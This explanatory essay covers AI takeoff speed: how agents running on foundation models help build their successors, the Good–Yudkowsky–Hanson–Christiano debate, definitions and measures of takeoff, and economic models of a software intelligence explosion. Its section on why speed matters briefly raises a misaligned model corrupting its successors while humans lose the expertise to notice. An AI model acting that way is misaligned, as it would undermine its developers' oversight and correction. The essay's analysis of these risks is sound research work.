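# AI takeoff speed when progress runs through foundation-model agents: gradual or fast?

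## What is an AI takeoff, and what changes when progress runs through AI agents?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human-level ability to AI far above it. Takeoff speed is how long that transition takes, and writers have to state where they think it starts and ends. Guesses have ranged from hours to decades. For most of its history, the question was a thought experiment about a machine that nobody knew how to build. It now concerns agents that run on foundation models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use these agents to help build the next ones.

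### From foundation model to agent

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Training adjusts the network's weights, a very long list of numbers that encodes what the network has learned. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right tokens slightly more probable. Predicting text well requires knowledge of grammar, facts and working code, so the model learns a good deal about all three.

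Post-training makes this text predictor useful. Developers usually start with examples of good answers and then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The checker can be automatic for code, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on such fast feedback, and that progress in a subject like biology may have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference, and a single answer costs a tiny fraction of what the training did.

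A model on its own only produces output such as text. An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that gives it a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. If a test fails, the error message is in the model's next input, so the model can try a fix. An agent can also start other agents and give them parts of the job.

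### Once around the research cycle

AI development at a leading company repeats a cycle of idea, code, experiment, training run and release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides this work into engineering (code, infrastructure and training) and research (deciding what to test and interpreting the results). Agents have taken on much more of the engineering than of the research.

Choosing which research ideas to test is still mostly a human job. For example, a researcher might decide to test whether a different mix of training data would make a model better at long proofs. Agents can do some of this work. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open safety problem, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result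 didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The team then has to turn the idea into code. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most new code at the companies that develop AI. Next, the team tests the idea. A full-size test would cost far too much, so the team trains small models with and without the new data and compares them. Agents can launch these runs, read the logs and fix what breaks. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate, and it tried one setting after another until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. That took about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days.

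If the change holds up, it goes into the big training run, which can last three months or more. Agents can monitor the run and write faster code for the next one, but most of that time is spent on computation by the chips. The company then tests the model and releases it. Its own staff typically use the new model before the public does, so the model can start work on its successor right away.

People call this loop recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and no company has such a system yet. In the looser sense of AI helping to build better AI, recursive self-improvement is already happening.

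### Arrival, duration and smoothness

Arguments about takeoff tend to mix up when human-level AI arrives, how long the transition then lasts, and whether it is smooth.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on what counts as arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap exists because full automation also requires the economy to deploy the machines.

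Human-level AI could take a very long time to arrive, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human, could still follow very soon after. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, in a passage quoted in the talk *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, that getting to human-level AI looks much harder than getting from there to superintelligence.

A smooth transition can still be short. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared such a transition to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. His example was the researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

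The vocabulary makes this worse, because "slow takeoff" became the usual name for a smooth one. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, admitted to having long taken the phrase to mean more calendar time. A smooth takeoff might well take less time, since AI would contribute to AI development from early on, whereas a sharp one suggests that nobody seriously applied AI to the task until near the end. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) had also complained about the phrase. Its defenders liked to claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. He called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today, and it comes "sooner" only if you count back from superintelligence.

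### The argument from Good to Christiano

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a 1951 talk in which Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good (1962), a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described how this could happen. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

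Good's 1965 version became the standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's proviso that this would be the last invention people need ever make only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000, which did not happen. His argument also doesn't establish how fast a takeoff would be, because it doesn't specify how long each redesign takes or whether each improvement is as large as the one before.

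Much of the later debate has been an attempt to fill that gap. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked whether anyone would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to improve one another, and plans to expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart's team was a close real example. Its whole purpose was to build tools for building better tools, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community, and he saw no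 reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that self-improvement breaks the pattern, using a bond as an example. If you spend the interest, your total returns grow linearly, y = mt, but if you reinvest it, growth depends on what you already have, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Human brains working on technology stay roughly the same from one generation to the next, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking is reinvesting at several levels at once. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out or to accelerate very rapidly ("FOOM"), and thought that only a very narrow range of conditions would produce a gradual path between the two.

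A reader objected under the post that m can take any value, and that a small m gives a slow exponential. The reader was right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's real claim was about how the returns themselves change as the AI gets smarter, and he had no measurements of that. He didn't believe the mathematics could predict a trajectory and made only qualitative predictions.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider audience. It expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it further.

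The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a smooth takeoff in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Alexander (2022) explains his reasoning in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Before people can build something impressive, they can usually build a slightly worse version, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already be transforming the world. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

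On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay live and then debated him. MIRI (2021), the institute where Yudkowsky worked, published a transcript that November. Christiano's main point about the feedback loop was that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but asked how long the gap would be, since it might be a month or an hour. He argued that in a feedback loop, a small change in input can produce a large change in output. For example, the reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones, but runs away if each produces 1.001.

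Alexander mostly agreed with Christiano, and his reasoning has held up. Coding assistants were probably already making AI research a little easier in 2022. A sudden takeoff would require a wide gap between AI that helps a little and AI that does everything, and he saw no evidence of one. AI might fall in between, like the interns in many laboratories who do much of the work but still need the professor for the hard parts.

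### What agents on foundation models change

The AI in the 2008 debate was a program that might improve itself by rewriting its own source code. Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* doubted this at the time, guessing that a working AI would have fairly little code and that its mind would be mostly learned coefficients, which are much harder to redesign. Foundation models turned out close to that guess. Their ability is stored in their weights, and getting much better weights has so far meant training, which takes months and a great many chips. Methods such as repeatedly post-training the same model can shorten this cycle, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far they can go.

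The ease of copying AI agents, however, favors a faster takeoff. Educating one human researcher takes decades, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. Allowing for a factor of ten error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

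That estimate assumes that agents are expert across all of AI research, which none yet are, and that they cost about as much to run as today's. It also assumes that the company uses all its computing capacity to run them, leaving none for customers or experiments. And 20 million copies would often duplicate one another's work. Still, even a small fraction of them would be an enormous research staff, and the staff would improve whenever the model did. Better software can be used in the research almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Much of the current debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress from software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

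The partly capable systems that Christiano expected have also arrived. Anthropic staff first pasted short snippets of code from chatbots, then worked with agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. So the early part of the loop has been gradual, which is evidence against a sudden takeoff in which little happens until the end. It is weaker evidence about what happens once people are no longer the slowest part of the loop.

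Agents also affect Hanson's argument that progress takes thousands of small insights, which he thought only a large community could produce. Anthropic argues that most AI progress between rare breakthroughs is incremental: scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in the claim, but if it's right, agents are best at this incremental work, and a single company can run a large community of them on its own chips.

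### Why the speed matters

The slower a takeoff is, the more mistakes people can correct. In a slow one, as Alexander describes it, developers can test systems just below human level and bring governments in, while in a fast one safety methods have to be ready beforehand and work without trial and error. Some defences can't speed up much. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that accelerates the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture the vaccine and get it to each person. They also worry that people who no longer do the research will lose the opportunity and expertise to notice what has gone wrong in it, and that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developers') could corrupt its successors. A rapid takeoff could also upset the balance of power by turning a modest lead into a decisive one, because checks between states,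 companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think the others. One problem with a slow takeoff is that so many governments and companies would shape the outcome that none of them would control it.

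## How is takeoff speed defined and measured?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known scale. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, which leaves a gap between days and months. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, with a point in between where a system is as capable as all of human civilisation. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous. This is a bigger problem than the gap in the scale. For example, if an AI writes better code than anyone alive but can't plan a project, it's unclear whether takeoff has begun. Later writers have mostly tried to replace Bostrom's end points with ones that people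 can check.

### Timing the gap between two levels of ability

Davidson measures from a much earlier point, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it can do them all. A task counts as soon as AI could readily do it, even if no firm uses AI for it yet, so this definition measures ability rather than economic effect.

Davidson's takeoff period also ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, at human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson treats the step from there to superintelligence as a separate period. So a person can consistently expect takeoff to last three years by Davidson's definition and a week by Bostrom's.

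The length of a takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson got longer takeoffs when he counted from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead of the tasks in the whole economy, because he expected AI to take over AI research first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of the research and speeding up its own development, so it would reach 100% of the economy's tasks quickly.

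The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of how AI might automate its own development, uses a ladder of milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI.
- A superhuman AI researcher can also replace the researchers. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments, is as good as if every researcher matched the company's best.
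- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead still. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- A "top-human-expert-dominating" AI at least matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.
- Artificial superintelligence beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

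The group usually reports takeoff as the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence. Its milestone definitions are unusually exact, but the higher milestones are hard to observe. The group measures the gaps between researchers in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher must be nine above it, which fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach. The group gets around this by imagining a pool of researchers drawn from any number of parallel Earths. That works in a simulation, but a company couldn't use it to announce that it had reached the milestone.

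Moving a milestone also changes the measured speed. The group used to measure takeoff from a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company with 30 times its actual number of coders, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The automated coder has a lower bar, so it arrives earlier, and a takeoff measured from it is longer even if AI progress is the same.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed milestones that sound closer to something a manager could estimate. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field's vocabulary by the economist Tom Cunningham (2026), quotes them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when AIs could just barely keep it producing without any humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", productivity would rise if the humans left. The time AI research takes to go from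 adequacy to supremacy would be another measure of takeoff speed, and it doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

### Waiting for world output to double

Christiano's prediction about world output also serves as a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require defining intelligence. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 4% a year, doubling takes almost 18 years. The test therefore compares two stages of very rapid growth, and it can't classify a takeoff until that growth has occurred.

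Other economic definitions have thresholds of a similar size. According to Cunningham's survey, the economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, and Davidson defines "explosive growth" as anything above 30%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year, so that a rebound from a slump doesn't count.

Governments already measure output, so a definition based on it is easier to apply than one based on parallel Earths. But Yudkowsky objected, in his 2021 debate with Christiano, that there might be no boom to measure. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Even if he is wrong about that, output rises only after firms have deployed AI, so slow adoption could keep growth ordinary while AI went far past human ability. Christiano's test is a reasonable way to settle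 his disagreement with Yudkowsky over whether weaker AI would transform the world first, but it would give poor warning of rapid progress in AI.

### Counting years of progress per year

A more direct approach compares the current pace of AI progress with its past pace. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham also quotes, describe a software intelligence explosion as multiple years of AI progress compressed into one, without specifying how many. Anthropic has set a risk threshold at a doubling of the pace.

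In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives a simple formula for a tenfold speed-up in AI progress. If A(t) is the level that AI would reach by time t with human researchers alone, the speed-up turns this into A(10t), so each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace. Once AI does much of the research, A(t) becomes hypothetical, and people have to estimate it from earlier trends.

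*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems are sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or training compute. This definition captures whether progress will keep speeding up, which neither a duration nor a multiple shows. In the paper's basic model, acceleration is self-sustaining if algorithmic efficiency grows at a higher percentage rate when its level is higher, with those inputs held fixed. This happens when a 1% increase in efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%.

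The definition has no minimum speed. Growth that rises from 10% a year to 11% and then 12% qualifies if AI alone is responsible. If growth jumps to ten times its old pace and then holds steady, the period after the jump does not qualify. The acceleration need not last, because returns can fall as part of the work becomes a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They also distinguish whether AI could do the research as well as people at equal cost from whether it actually does the research, since companies might keep employing people because of regulation or slow adoption.

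### What people have meant by recursive self-improvement

The authors avoided defining takeoff through recursive self-improvement because the phrase has too many meanings. Cunningham's survey shows how its meaning has changed. In Yudkowsky's early work, it described "seed AI", a system designed to understand and modify itself. Bostrom used it for an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which then does the same. By 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies rises at a compounding rate.

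A note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classifies current uses of the phrase by how strong the feedback has to be. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use it for any feedback in which a model's abilities help produce better models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic requires full autonomy. Ord's definition is among the broadest, and includes cases where humans do almost all the work or where the gains soon fade.

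Better vocabulary would reduce disagreement about takeoff speed but not eliminate it. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasters still disagree substantially when they share the same definitions and information. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Scoring the models

All these definitions depend on some measure of how capable AI is. One candidate is the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. To illustrate the scale, Cunningham and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

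The slope of the index, in points per year, is useful because the index rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at roughly 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm, or about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute and 15 for each tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the index depends only on the product of the two, called effective compute.

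You can then calculate how fast the index should rise if progress is steady. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, both within the range of estimates in the paper. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so the index should rise by 6.5 × ln 12, or about 16 points a year. If the line gets steeper, either companies are adding compute faster or their algorithms are improving faster. The slope doesn't show which, so a steeper line isn't by itself evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

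The index also has the same gaps as its benchmarks. If AI improves mainly in subjects with fast feedback, such as coding and mathematics, averaging the available tests could make that uneven progress look general.

The other common measure is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, such as 50%, where length is how long the task takes a person. METR's tasks take people up to 16 hours, and its current test suite can't measure horizons beyond that.

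### Why the shape of a curve depends on its scale

Ord argues that whether a measure of AI is growing exponentially or faster can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. His clearest example is chess. In the model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

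The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which some papers contrast with faster progress elsewhere. But if a program gains 400 Elo points every decade, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten every decade, which is exponential growth. In general, if a measure A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, then its logarithm B grows linearly, with dB/dt = k.

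The Epoch index has the same ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so a steady gain of 16 points a year counts as steady exponential growth. If they had used the index itself, the same gain would be a shrinking percentage each year, so progress would appear to slow. Algorithmic efficiency is less ambiguous because halving the compute needed for a given result means the same thing at any level.

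Some facts about a curve don't depend on the scale used to measure ability. If A goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. Changing the scale also doesn't change the date on which a curve crosses a particular level of ability, so the time between two milestones stays the same, as does the factor of ten in A(10t). This is a good reason to prefer these two measures to claims about whether a curve bends upwards, which depend on the scale.

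Even a rise to infinity can be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, which becomes infinite when a system's accuracy reaches 100% because the system never fails. On a graph of accuracy, the curve simply reaches 100%. Ord draws a comparison with physics, where the first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre was real.

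Time horizons behave similarly. In a simplified model, an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it gets through 90% of hours without one, it has an even chance of finishing a task that takes about 6.6 hours. At 99%, that task length rises to about 69 hours, and at 99.9% to about 690. The last improvement prevents less than one fatal mistake per hundred hours but multiplies the time horizon by ten, and an agent that never made fatal mistakes would have an infinite horizon.

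The AI Futures Project expects the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially. The group argues that some AI will eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of every length, which requires the trend to reach infinity at some point, and an ordinary exponential never does. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped develop the group's model, switched from the faster curve to a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, the forecast arrival of the automated coder moved five years later.

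The argument is sound, but an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability only on the kinds of task in the test. Ord points out that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system could solve much harder problems with much less computation. A sudden jump in time horizon would be a striking result about routine computer work, but it wouldn't establish that an intelligence explosion was under way.

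### One example under each definition

Suppose AI speeds up AI software research to ten times its human-only pace over 18 months, while companies keep adding chips at their usual rate and world output grows 4% a year.

If the pace of software progress rises by a steady percentage, those 18 months bring as much progress as almost six years at the old rate, and each year afterwards brings as much as ten. World output grows by 6% over the same 18 months.

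When software progress becomes ten times faster, the Epoch index rises only about five times faster, because the part that comes from additional chips hasn't sped up. With the growth rates used earlier, the index goes from gaining 16 points a year to gaining about 80. Even this increase assumes that better algorithms can fully substitute for more training compute.

| Definition | Start and end, or threshold | Result in the example |
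|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's durations | Human-level AI to superintelligence, in minutes to centuries | Moderate, if both fall within the 18 months |
| Davidson's task shares | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI able to do 100%, in years | Fast, if both fall within the 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's milestones | Automated coder to artificial superintelligence, in years | Fast if both have arrived, otherwise unfinished or not begun |
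| Christiano's test | Output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | No takeoff of either kind so far |
| Explosive growth | Output grows more than 30% a year | No |
| Years compressed into one | Several years of progress in a year, from software alone | Yes, ten years of software progress |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress speeds up with outside inputs fixed | Possibly during the 18 months, but not at a steady tenfold pace |

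Davidson's definition needs information that the example doesn't contain. Growth of 4% doesn't show that AI is unable to do most of the economy's work, since firms may not have adopted it yet. An AI that is superb at machine-learning research might also be able to do only 15% of all cognitive tasks, which is too few for takeoff to have started under his definition.

Whether the acceleration was self-sustaining depends on its cause. The pace rose during the 18 months, but the stock of chips was growing too, so you would need to know whether the pace would have risen without the added chips. Once the pace settles at ten times the old rate, progress is no longer accelerating and the definition doesn't apply. Ord warns that this steady tenfold pace could still bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even though the fundamental shape of the curve wouldn't change.

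## When does AI research done by AI keep speeding up, and when does it fade?

When AI systems improve AI software, more of them can run or each becomes more capable, which speeds up further research. But the easy improvements also run out, which slows it down. Progress accelerates if research capacity grows faster than the problems get harder. Otherwise it fades, though it can be very fast before it does.

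Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy example of how progress can slow down. One AI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. The next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months. The number of AIs doubles each time but the number of papers needed triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

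Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before: 2, then 3, then 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, each 75% as long as the last. The endless series adds up to 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Research gets harder in both versions, but doublings come faster if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slower if each needs more.

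### The equation behind the argument

Most economic models of a software intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is the effective amount of research labour, whether human or AI.

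The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. They call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could improve the software by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 1, the same staff adds a fixed amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

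Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ / A^β. With a fixed human staff, E^λ stays the same while A^β grows, so progress slows. AI companies have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Full automation changes the equation because E then depends on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So E = kA, where k is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

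(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate of A rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. People usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt after the substitution. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β, so they give the same threshold for acceleration. Away from that threshold, their values differ unless β = 1. For example, when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, λ/β is 2 but Ord's r is 1.25.

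The ratio is useful because you can estimate it before AI does all the research. Suppose software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates. E^λ / A^β can stay constant only if λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software quality) / (growth rate of research effort)

If software doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r is 1.5. That estimate also applies to AI researchers if their work brings the same returns as human work did.

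### How quickly would progress accelerate?

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. They round this up to nine doublings, which take:

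4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the old pace takes about five weeks.

With infinitely many doublings, the same sum comes to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, so all the doublings after the ninth would have to happen in about seven weeks. Real research would hit some limit first. The tenfold speed-up comes shortly before the equation stops making sense, so the 17-month figure also deserves some caution.

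The result also depends heavily on λ and β. The table repeats the calculation with other values, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The last two rows use the low ends of the estimated ranges of r for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
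| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% as long | 21 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The same | 3.4 years |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 | 21% longer | 8 years |
| 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 | 54% longer | 33 years |

The top two rows have the same r but different speeds, so r alone doesn't determine how long an explosion would take. The same is true of a fade. With λ = 1 and β = 1.37, r is again 0.73, but nine doublings take almost 12 years instead of eight.

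The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because all the times in the table are proportional to it. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace. Eth and Davidson expect a company that has just automated its research to have far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones, and for illustration they assume the first doubling takes one month. That would shorten the 17 months to less than four.

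Progress that fades can therefore still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. They consider this roughly similar to the combined yearly improvement from software and hardware in leading AI systems when they wrote. But this progress would begin when AI could already do all of AI research, and it could take AI well past human ability before it slowed.

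An explosion would also fade eventually, because r has to fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. Nine doublings would use up fewer than three of those orders of magnitude.

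Eth and Davidson support the idea of a distant limit by comparing AI with people. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 already used close to 10^26. If brains can learn with so few operations, AI training probably could too. This makes a gain in training efficiency of two or more orders of magnitude plausible, but it is only weak evidence for a gain of 16 orders of magnitude.

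### Where the estimates of r come from

The figures in Chan and colleagues' example come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured software quality mainly with existing estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For example, a paper counted towards language models if the database tagged it with both deep learning and natural language processing.

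The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were wide. They ran from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For instance, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill's measure of software progress was also crude, because they had only an average rate of improvement for each field and had to assume that progress had been steady.

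Computer chess has much better data, because people have recorded the ratings of chess programs for decades. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated r for chess at about 0.8, so its best data suggested that progress fades. But the chess programs it covered didn't use deep learning and may be a poor guide to models that do. Returns also evidently vary a lot between kinds of software, since Eth and Davidson report that the same analysis found an r of 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

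The λ of 1.40 is also suspect, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 (2^1.4) times as fast, while λ is at most 1 in the usual theory. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They explain that the data can't determine λ and β separately, and they hope that the ratio of the two is more reliable.

If the ratio r is right, correcting λ to 1 slows the acceleration only modestly. With β = 0.72, progress becomes ten times faster after about 23 months instead of 17. But if β is right, correcting λ to 1 lowers r to 0.99, and the acceleration disappears.

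Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers, using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so combined inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, r, is therefore 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate for a leading company doesn't account for a fixed stock of chips, which in their simplest model would cut r to about a third of that value.

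This figure is also biased, because it omits the outside research that OpenAI benefits from. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise r.

### Did researchers make the progress, or did chips?

All these estimates come from a period when the AI industry's computing power was growing enormously. The number of researchers grew too, so it's hard to tell how much of the software progress they would have made without the additional chips.

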